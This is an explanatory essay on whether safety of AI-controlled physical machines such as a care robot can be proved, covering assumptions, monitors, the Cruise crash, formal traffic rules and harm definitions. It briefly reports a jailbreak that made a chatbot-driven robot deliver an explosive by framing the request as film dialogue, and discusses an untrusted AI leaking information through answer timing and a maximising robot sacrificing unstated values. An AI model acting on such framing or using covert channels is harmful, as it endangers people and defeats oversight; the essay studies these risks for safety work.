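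Teams can now apply to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* for money to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to meet goals they couldn't otherwise reach. According to its funding page, the teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood long attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Security matters for a care robot too, because an attacker who takes over its software could switch off the braking rule.

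Some of the remaining work is closer to robots. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world, and another led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. ARIA also let the first-round projects on physical systems run to their planned end. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

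ARIA cancelled the round that was meant to demonstrate guarantees for physical systems, so the programme did not show that they are possible. The reasons ARIA gives do not include that such guarantees turned out to be impossible. Its decision to stop paying for machine learning is a sign of confidence that AI will get better at proofs, but it is not evidence about world models of homes. Ammann writes that an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and she suggests trained certificates instead. Her plan still includes physical systems at a later stage and lists robots in human environments among its possible applications.

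## Which assumptions would a guarantee rest on, and can they be checked?

AI systems may soon write most of the proofs, but the maker of the care robot will still need to know how often a proof's assumptions fail and whether anyone would notice in time.

### What the corridor proof takes for granted

A guarantee about a machine in the physical world generally needs seven kinds of assumption. The table gives an example of each for the care robot.

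| Assumption | Example | How makers check it today | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine moves as the model describes | The brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared | Brake tests on a bench and on sample floors | A floor unlike the samples |
| Sensor errors stay within limits | Distances are right to within 0.10 metres | Calibration against a better instrument | Objects the sensor doesn't detect at all |
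| The hardware works | No motor or processor fails during a trip | Component failure rates, self-tests, duplicate parts | One cause that disables a part and its duplicate |
| People stay within limits | Nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second | Measurements of how people walk | A running grandson |
| The machine stays in its operating area | The robot drives only on level floors | Maps and virtual boundaries | A map with a mistake in it |
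| Attackers have limited power | Nobody can switch off the braking rule | Attacks by hired testers | An attack the testers didn't think of |
| The software hasn't changed | The robot runs the program in the proof | Digital signatures, new tests after each update | A fault that was there before anyone signed it |

Assumptions about the machine are the easiest to check, because the maker can test brakes and circuits repeatedly. Checking that the software is unchanged is also fairly easy, because a digital signature no longer matches if anyone alters the program, so the robot can reject an altered version.

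Checks on assumptions about people are the weakest. The maker can measure how volunteers walk, but the woman isn't one of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate people's attention while they work, for example by tracking their gaze or recording their brain activity. If the woman is looking towards the robot, it might assume that she won't step in front of it, but she may be looking at the clock behind it.

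A list like this also omits whatever nobody thought to write down. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that the world models AI systems learn from data predict well, but that their operating limits and assumptions usually go unstated. A learned model may capture that crashes are more common in poor visibility. But to decide whether a car can keep driving as fog thickens, engineers also need to know how the fog affects the car's sensors and how that changes the safe speed.

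### How failed assumptions limit a proved bound

Let A mean that every assumption holds during a given hour. Harm can happen in an hour when A is true or in one when it is false:

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A)

The last term can't be larger than P(not A), so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and A) + P(not A)

A proof limits only the first term on the right. Suppose it shows that this term is at most one in a million per hour, but the assumptions fail once in 1,000 hours. The total is then 1,001 in a million per hour. Making the proven limit a thousand times smaller would only reduce the total to just over 1,000 in a million.

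This bound may be far too pessimistic, because a failed assumption often does no harm. If only one such failure in 100 hurts someone, the real risk is about 11 in a million. But the proof doesn't cover the hours when A is false, so the figure of one in 100 has to come from tests or experience.

The chance that at least one of the seven assumptions fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. For that sum to stay below one in a million per hour, each assumption could fail at most once in 7 million hours. By the 3/n rule, the maker would need 21 million hours without a violation to show this for a single assumption. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would take about seven months to provide that evidence, if they detected every violation. The maker could collect it only after selling the robots.

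### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal proofs won't give strong guarantees against the most serious dangers from AI. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers Dickson's main objections.

Dickson's first objection is that proofs are about symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land or that a transistor in its computer wouldn't fail. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk on Mars missions.

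He also argues that the dangers people worry about most are too complex to model. To predict how a new virus affects a person, he says, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would also need accurate data about the starting situation, and nobody can measure a human body or brain in enough detail.

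Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but answers that a sound over-approximation doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting situation either. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a human body. She accepts that this check isn't possible yet and that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

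Sound models are easier to build for short time horizons. If the woman moves at no more than 2 metres per second, she will be within 2 metres of her present position one second from now. A minute from now she could be 120 metres away, so under the same model she could be anywhere in her home. The maker can therefore prove that the robot is safe for a second or two and renew the proof as the robot drives.

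Ammann also relies on runtime monitors to catch errors in the model. She gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that anyone can make it sound, because nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. She suggests that a monitor could compensate for the lack of a proven limit.

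In reply to a related objection about machines that make DNA, Omohundro said that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse to make any others. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed that a computer should work out which sequences are harmful. Proving that a machine follows a list is much easier, but the board must then make the difficult judgement, and the guarantee assumes that the board's list contains no mistakes.

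### When a sound model leaves no room to move

Ammann's reply works well for temperatures, but a sound model of people may forbid nearly everything a care robot is for. The corridor robot reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it drives at speed v, it covers 0.1v + v²/2 metres before it stops, which takes 0.1 + v seconds. If a person can approach at speed w, the robot may drive at speed v only when the distance D between them satisfies

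0.1v + v²/2 + w × (0.1 + v) ≤ D

The table shows the highest speed this allows, up to the robot's limit of 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance to the nearest person | If people move at up to 2 m/s | If people move at up to 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 metres | 0.80 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 1 metre | 0.35 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| 0.5 metres | 0.14 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.4 metres | 0.09 m/s | 0 |
| 0.2 metres | 0 | 0 |

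If the model allows for the running grandson, the robot can be proven safe only if it stands still whenever anyone is within 0.4 metres. The same rule applied to its arm would stop it from handing over a cup of tea.

The maker could instead allow gentle contact and limit the force. The proof would then need a sound model of how easily the woman bruises and how steady she is on her feet. Or the maker could assume that people near the robot move slowly, which is sometimes false. Either choice would make the robot useful again, but would also increase P(not A).

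How the robot's words affect her is even harder to model. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The post proposes limiting how much an untrusted AI can communicate by requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and an AI could send extra information by answering some questions faster than others. A robot that chooses among 1,024 prepared sentences can convey up to 10 bits each time it speaks.

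Ammann concedes much of this. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over large numbers. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households fairly well, but a care robot has to respond to one person, whose behavior is harder to predict. She expects the approach to work best for systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

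Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was another of the critiques she answered, replied that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound models were feasible, and asked for a working demonstration. He is too pessimistic about machines with simple surroundings, because the ground-robot proofs use such a model. But no one seems to have produced a demonstration for a robot that hands things to people.

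### Does known physics close the gap?

Some supporters of provable safety think physics can supply much of the missing model. They cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for everything in ordinary experience. Experiments have confirmed the theory at particle energies of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Nothing in the woman's corridor comes near that limit except the occasional cosmic ray.

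They add that a proof doesn't have to simulate every particle. For example, if a mass m moves on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, its energy

E = mv²/2 + kx²/2

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so the mass can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the motion.

Sceptics reply that a complete theory of particles isn't a usable model of a kitchen. Physicists can't calculate how water freezes from the Standard Model alone. Engineers use separate approximations for fluids, friction and semiconductors, fit them to measurements and add safety margins for effects they can't model. Defenders answer that engineers usually know what each approximation leaves out and can add it back if they need more accuracy. Sceptics doubt this because engineers often take the higher-level rules from experiments without deriving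 them from more basic physics.

Whichever side of this argument is right, the maker of the care robot has to account for facts that no one can derive from the laws of physics. The laws of motion give the stopping distance as v²/(2b), but the braking rate b depends on the wheels, the floor and whether someone has just spilled tea. A person or a sensor has to measure these things and locate the slippers the woman left on the floor, and the measurements can be wrong.

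### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and released it in a filing with the state's utilities regulator. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* using that analysis and a law firm's report on Cruise's response. He warns readers to expect both reports to favour Cruise.

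The empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She walked through the taxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The taxi's own predictions are consistent with the Nissan hitting the woman, but its software doesn't consider a collision between two other road users |
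| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It detects something in the lane and sends the first brake command, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
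| 1.83 s | It drives off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation in the same analysis that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Simple arithmetic supports him, since a car braking from 18.4 mph at 8 metres per second squared needs about 4.2 metres, or 14 feet, to stop. That left roughly 0.3 seconds for any delay, and the taxi took 0.53 seconds to send the command to brake.

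The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software estimated the point of impact and chose a response from a set of rules. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. The rules treated a side impact as less severe and had the car pull over to the outermost lane and stop. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. But the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and applied the rule for pulling over.

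The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this rule should have kept it there. But its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. That morning, staff had cleaned the taxi's sensors and run calibration tests after it signaled that one camera needed recalibrating. A proof that the program always followed its collision rules might therefore have been valid. But the proof would have assumed that the tracked position just before an impact is accurate and that the map is right, and both assumptions failed. The rules depended on sensor data during a crash, when the data are often least reliable because people and cars are too close for the sensors to detect properly.

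Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 units and estimates that all of them had this defect. According to NHTSA, Cruise said it could make a car pull over instead of staying put after hitting a person low on the ground.

A simple, cautious rule would have been for the car to wait for confirmation from remote staff before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car could have avoided the dragging this way. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because people had criticised it for blocking streets. If so, the company chose its fallback to address that criticism and made it more dangerous in a situation its engineers hadn't planned for.

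### Monitoring assumptions while the machine runs

A runtime monitor can't make a false assumption true, but it can trigger a safe response before anyone gets hurt. The maker of the care robot might do this for the brakes:

1. Each time the robot brakes, the monitor measures how fast it slows down.
2. If it slows at only 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 1, the assumption about the floor has failed.
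3. The monitor then lowers the top speed from 0.8 to 0.58 metres per second. At that speed the robot can still stop within 0.40 metres on the slippery floor.

If the robot doesn't brake hard until there is a chair in front of it, the monitor detects the slippery floor too late. For the monitor to detect it in time, the robot would have to test its brakes gently every few metres, while it still has plenty of room.

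Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. A monitor reduces the part of the risk that the proof leaves open:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and A) + P(A fails undetected) + P(A fails, detected, but the fallback fails)

Suppose the assumptions fail once in 1,000 hours, the monitor detects 99 per cent of the failures in time, and the fallback works 999 times in 1,000. With the proved bound of one in a million, the total falls from 1,001 to about 12 in a million per hour. Most of the remaining risk comes from failures the monitor misses. To support the figure of 99 per cent, the maker could deliberately cause 300 failures and check that the monitor detects them all. This is far less work than 21 million hours of observation, but these failures have to resemble the ones that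 will happen in homes.

A monitor can detect only what some sensor measures. If the distance sensor fails to detect the legs of a walking frame, a monitor that uses the same sensor will report no problem. A separate sensor in the bumper might help. In the Cruise crash, a check on the wheels ended the dragging, although the software never detected that the car was dragging a person. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

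Engineers also have to decide what each warning means. Zou observes that perception software, simulators, monitors and safety arguments may each define the operating limits differently. For example, the braking monitor might accept anything above 0.8 metres per second squared while the proof requires 1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future machines should also monitor whether their requirements still suit the situation. A requirement to pull over after a collision, for instance, is sensible when two cars have touched but dangerous when somebody is under the car.

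All of this helps only if the machine has a safe fallback. A car can often stop, which in driving automation is called reaching a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not that the risk is as low as possible.

An aircraft can't stop, so its monitor has to give warning much earlier. Suppose a delivery drone can fly for 30 minutes and can land only where it took off. After t minutes of outward flight, it has 30 − t minutes left and needs t to get back, so it must turn back by minute 15. If a headwind doubles the time it needs to return, it must turn back by minute 10. A monitor that correctly detects the wind at minute 14 is too late to help, because the drone then needs 28 minutes to return and has only 16 left.

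In the version of the Simplex design that Ammann describes, the monitor only has to check two steps ahead. But the proof about the drone's backup has to cover the whole flight home, including the wind.

### Assurance cases, standards and rules

No single proof or test covers all seven assumptions, so engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, such as Waymo's safety case. Zou describes safety assurance as building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. This work continues as long as the system is in use.

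An assurance case starts with a claim and divides it until each part has evidence. For the care robot, the top claim might be that it injures someone less than once in a million hours in homes with level floors. One branch would contain the stopping theorem, and others would contain brake measurements, sensor tests, attacks by hired testers and the results for the monitor. Each assumption would have a stated failure rate and a rule for what happens when it fails, such as stopping all the robots until someone has found the cause. The inequality then shows whether the failure rates are low enough to support the top claim.

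The people who write an assurance case can overlook a branch of the argument. Before the crash, a reviewer of Cruise's rules could have asked what would happen if the car lost track of a person it had just hit. Some staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through a crash like this one. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which events are reasonable shouldn't replace methodical safety engineering.

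Standards now address this kind of problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works but the intended function isn't good enough. Koopman cites it because the Cruise crash fits that description. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case. Neither standard requires a formal proof that the machine is safe.

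The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of machines whose behaviour changes as they learn will have to assess the hazards that such changes could foreseeably cause after sale. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These duties match two rows of the table above, the operating area and unchanged software. Makers have to show that they meet them through a risk assessment and technical documents, but the regulation doesn't set a numerical limit like the θ in a probabilistic guarantee.

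Zheng and colleagues want makers to publish their assumptions, fallbacks and known limitations in a standard form, so that outsiders can compare machines and check whether the assumptions still hold. Outsiders would also need to be told when an assumption had failed, and the Cruise case shows that a company may not volunteer this. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The law firm that Cruise hired found that staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators that day. But poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody pointed out what it showed. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

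## Can human values be written as a specification?

If every assumption about brakes, sensors and people held, the care robot would do what its specification φ requires. Whether that is good for the woman would depend on what someone had written in φ.

Engineers can already specify limits on distance, speed and contact force, because the robot only has to compare a measurement with a number. Traffic law is harder to specify, because legislators wrote it for people and it covers courtesy and order as well as collisions.

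### One traffic rule in logic

German law allows drivers to overtake only on the left. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated this rule into linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ○ means "at the next moment" and U means "until". The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". For a car and any other vehicle near it, the rule is

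□[¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway) → ¬(behind ∧ ○(behind U right U in-front))]

The part after the arrow forbids a sequence in which the car is behind the other vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. The part before the arrow contains the exceptions, which are lanes that leave the main road, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and town roads that aren't motorways. The law also makes an exception for deceleration lanes beside slow traffic, but the formula has no separate term for it.

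The law also doesn't give the numbers needed to define several of these words. Esterle and his colleagues counted traffic as dense if a car had at least eight others within 20 metres. The law requires a "substantially higher speed" for overtaking, which they defined as a difference of 10 kilometres per hour, a figure from a court ruling about trucks.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, translates the same ban differently. It lets a car pass a traffic jam on the right only at a slightly higher speed than the jam. A car that passes the jam much faster breaks this rule but satisfies the formula above, which drops the ban in dense traffic. A proof that a car obeys the law therefore depends on which translation the verifier uses.

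"Safe distance" has the same problem. German drivers must be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula similar to the braking rule. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second with equally good brakes and the driver behind needs one second to react, the gap must be at least 30 metres. *MakSafe* (2026) tests a different rule, under which a car is safe if it would take more than two seconds to hit the one in front at their current speeds. Two cars at the same speed would never collide, so a gap of 2 metres at 30 metres per second counts as safe.

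The law can also contradict itself. Traffic on a motorway has the right of way over traffic that joins it, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts by ranking its rules. Keeping a safe distance comes first, obeying no-overtaking signs second and not passing on the right last, so a car may break a lower rule to keep a higher one. Choosing this order is a value judgement, even if few people would object to putting safety first.

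People can turn a body of social rules into formulas, but it takes a lot of work. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider hand-written rules too laborious to maintain as laws change. They trained a system based on a language model to match 310 Chinese legal provisions to driving situations. It found about 95 per cent of the correct matches, but roughly a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong.

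### A formal definition of harm

A specification that said "the robot never harms anyone" would come closer to human values than any list of distances. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a mathematical definition of the word. Their model contains equations that describe what causes what, a utility u for each outcome, between 0 and 1, and a default utility d, which is the level that the person could reasonably expect. An action with outcome o harms the person if

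1. u(o) < d, and
2. there was an alternative action such that choosing this one instead caused o rather than some better outcome.

"Caused" usually means that the better outcome would have happened without the event. The definition also covers cases where something else would have done the same damage. If a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him.

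The default distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. If a man considers giving a friend some golf clubs and then keeps them, the friend is worse off than he might have been, but few would say the man harmed him. An American waiter who gets no tip has a better claim to have been harmed, because tips are a normal part of his income. The two cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the default.

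Now suppose the woman asks the care robot for a drink and the robot withholds it. The table shows how the verdict depends on what the modeller assumes. The amount of harm is calculated as in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), by subtracting the utility of what happened from either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. The utilities are invented.

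| Assumption | Utility of going thirsty | Utility of the drink | Utility of an ice cube | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is entitled to a drink when she asks | 0.4 | 0.9 | not in the model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The drink is a favour | 0.4 | 0.9 | not in the model | 0.4 | none |
| Her doctor has limited her fluids, and the doctor's utilities count | 0.7 | 0.2 | not in the model | 0.9 | none |
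| As above, but the robot could offer an ice cube | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

It takes a value judgement to decide what the woman can expect, whose view of her welfare counts, and which alternatives the robot should have considered. Beckers and his colleagues accept this, and say, for example, that a parent's utilities may be the right ones for deciding whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful. They see the freedom to choose a default as an advantage because it shows people exactly what they disagree about. That is useful in a dispute, but verification can't start until someone has settled it.

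In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson object that the definition counts too much as harm, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They instead compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Beckers and his colleagues reply that if the default is to do nothing, a hospital that treats no patients does no harm. By the same standard, a care robot that never fetched a drink would be harmless.

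### What an incomplete specification can cost

Any specification of what is good for the woman will probably leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the consequences of such omissions in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), using a model in which people care about several attributes of the world but the robot's objective includes only some of them.

Suppose the robot can work 10 hours a day. It spends s₁ hours cleaning and s₂ hours keeping the woman company. The true value to her is √s₁ + √s₂, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The robot now does 3 hours of each and is idle for the other 4. The maker tells it to clean as much as possible and doesn't mention company.

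| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the robot uses its idle hours first, the woman is better off for a while. A trial that ended at 7 hours of cleaning would show only improvement. After that, each extra hour of cleaning replaces an hour of keeping her company, and she ends up worse off than at the start.

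Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could still exchange a little of that attribute for more of what it has been told to increase. The overall result can still be an improvement, as the move to (10, 0) would have been if the robot had started with 1 hour of each, worth 2.

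Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a loss is certain:

- People prefer more of every attribute, and small changes in the world make small changes in value.
- Resources are limited, so at the limit the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- The objective omits at least one attribute and always rewards more of those it mentions, and the robot pursues it as far as possible.
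- For any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is therefore either impossible or bad.
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the true value falls to any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the loss stops at 0.30 because the woman can't have less than zero hours of company. If the maker had left out her savings instead, her balance could have fallen below zero, because the robot could have run up debts.

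The theorem applies to robots that maximise something. A robot that only has to keep 0.40 metres of free space doesn't try to maximise that space, so an incomplete braking rule doesn't lead to this kind of loss, though the rule can still miss the slippers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. They prove that, with a suitable objective, every gain the robot measures is then a real gain. In the example, the robot stops at 7 hours of cleaning and 3 of company, worth 4.38, close to the maximum of 4.47 at 5 hours of each. But the robot can keep company constant only if someone tells it to track company, and the problem arose because company was left out of the objective.

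The other remedy is for a person to check the robot regularly and change its objective or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could sacrifice an enormous amount of something else to gain a minute of cleaning before the first check. A person who wants the best worst case therefore has to switch it off at once. A guarantee requires two further assumptions, that the robot never unnecessarily reduces an attribute left out of its objective and that the person always names the attributes that currently matter most. Under these assumptions, small improvements in the objective are real improvements.

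At 7 hours of cleaning and 3 of company, for example, another hour of company is worth more than the last hour of cleaning, so the person should tell the robot to increase company. Value then rises to 4.47, but starts to fall again if nobody changes the instruction at that point. The person has to know what the robot is neglecting, which is hard to keep track of when there are hundreds of attributes.

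### Behaviour does not reveal preferences

The maker could try to avoid writing the list by having the robot watch what the woman does. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this can't work without assumptions about how people make mistakes. They describe behaviour π as the result of a decision method p applied to preferences R:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose the woman leaves her pills on the table every morning. She may not want them and act accordingly, she may want them and keep forgetting, or she may want them badly and always do the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for another year wouldn't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict that she leaves the pills on the table.

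Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible. For example, putting a minus sign in front of R and another in p is enough to change "she pursues what she wants" to "she pursues the opposite of what she wants".

People still work out each other's wishes every day because they share assumptions, for instance that someone who grimaces after swallowing a pill didn't enjoy it. Machines that learn what people want depend on the same assumptions. The theorem means that any proof that the robot serves the woman's preferences must assume something about her errors that no record of her choices could confirm.

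### When people disagree

Even if everyone's preferences were known, the robot would have to combine them. Suppose the woman refuses her pills again, and the three people involved rank the robot's options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | drop it | keep offering | report |
| Her daughter | keep offering | report | drop it |
| Her doctor | report | drop it | keep offering |

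Two of the three prefer dropping the matter to making further offers, two prefer further offers to a report, and two prefer a report to dropping the matter. So whichever option the robot chooses, a majority prefers another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that switching to another voting rule doesn't solve the problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it ranks one option above another if everyone does, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't always follow one person's preferences.

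Adding up welfare scores instead of combining rankings causes other conflicts. Peter Eckersley argued in 2018 that impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes for different groups of people, are a practical problem for AI systems that make important decisions about human lives. If a system adds up everyone's welfare, it will rank a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one that lives well. If it averages welfare, it may count the birth of a happy person as a loss because others are happier. The theorems show that every rule of this kind violates some principle that most people hold.

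Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would find the second policy worse. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a policy harms a particular group much more than the average. Someone then has to list the groups and choose the size of the penalty.

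### When the right action depends on the room

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argued in *Science Robotics* in 2026 that a robot often can't tell from an instruction alone whether following it would be dangerous, whereas a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives their example of a robot that may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

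A logical rule such as "pour only if no hand is under the spout" can handle this case, but it doesn't cover a cracked mug or a toddler reaching for the table. If 30 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen might matter, there are about a billion possible kitchens. A short rule may be right in nearly all of them, but to prove it right in all of them, the maker would need a general definition of "dangerous". Traffic law has the same problem, but courts have spent decades finding its exceptions.

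People can also fake the context. Researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instruction as film dialogue. Penn Engineering reports that the group recommends clearer written rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages, and training data showing which actions are unsafe. These measures should prevent some accidents, but none of them proves that a robot is aligned.

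### Specifying less

The maker could respond to all these difficulties by listing only things the robot must never do, such as entering the bedroom uninvited or putting a pill in the woman's mouth. People agree on many prohibitions, and the robot can't push a prohibition too far the way it can an objective. But the robot could obey them all by staying in its dock. Jian and colleagues note that even traffic law contains duties as well as prohibitions. A duty to bring a drink within ten minutes would make the robot more useful, but it would conflict with the doctor's limit on fluids.

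The maker could also write several specifications and require the robot to satisfy them all, but this works only where people already agree. Everyone's version would forbid scalding the woman, so that part would be as easy to prove as before. But if she forbids reports, her daughter forbids dropping the subject, and her doctor forbids repeated offers, the robot has no permitted action.

Eckersley proposes making the robot uncertain about its objective, for example by giving it a probability distribution over rankings. In the dispute about the pills, any single consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences, so the probabilities the robot assigns to those preferences add up to at most 2, and at least one of them can't be higher than two thirds. A robot this unsure has a reason to ask someone or choose a mild option, which may stop it from pursuing a mistaken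 goal to the end. However, the maker gives up a definite standard, and a verifier could prove only that an action is probably acceptable, according to weights that somebody chose.

Public deliberation could settle some of the numbers, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for risk limits. A single limit suits a vote well. If three people favour 1, 10 and 100 scalds per million hours, and each prefers limits closer to their own, 10 beats either alternative and there is no cycle. But the person who wanted 1 has to live with a robot riskier than she would accept. The public may also judge risks inconsistently. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, slower driverless cars would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death, but most buyers still prefer the faster ones after seeing the figures. A vote on how many scalds are acceptable also doesn't decide whether a fourth offer of the pills is a harm.

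The most radical reply is that a specification shouldn't mention human values at all. Some engineers who verify software worry that human values are too complicated to include in a specification, which everyone has to trust. If a specification contains 40 concerns and any two of them can interact, a proof may have to deal with 780 pairs. When engineers verify a program together with its compiler, the final theorem no longer has to mention the programming language, so a mistake in their description of the language can't make the theorem false. Similarly, an AI might build its own detailed model of people, while the theorem covers only a simpler goal that the model serves.

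This would make the specification easier to check, but people haven't agreed on what the simpler goal should be. For a compiler, engineers know what the final theorem should say, for example that the computer outputs the right numbers. For the care robot, they would have to find a statement that doesn't mention the woman but still guarantees that she is treated well. If they chose the wrong statement, the proof would still be valid but wouldn't protect her.

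## What do theorems about "provably beneficial" AI establish?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers shouldn't give a machine a fixed objective at all, because they can seldom write one that is complete and correct. He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences.
2. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
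3. It learns about them from what people do.

Russell calls machines built on these principles "provably beneficial". The maker of the care robot would no longer have to write a φ that covers lunch, pills and company, because the robot would infer what the woman wants by observing her behaviour. A theorem would show that the robot has a reason to ask her before acting and to let her switch it off.

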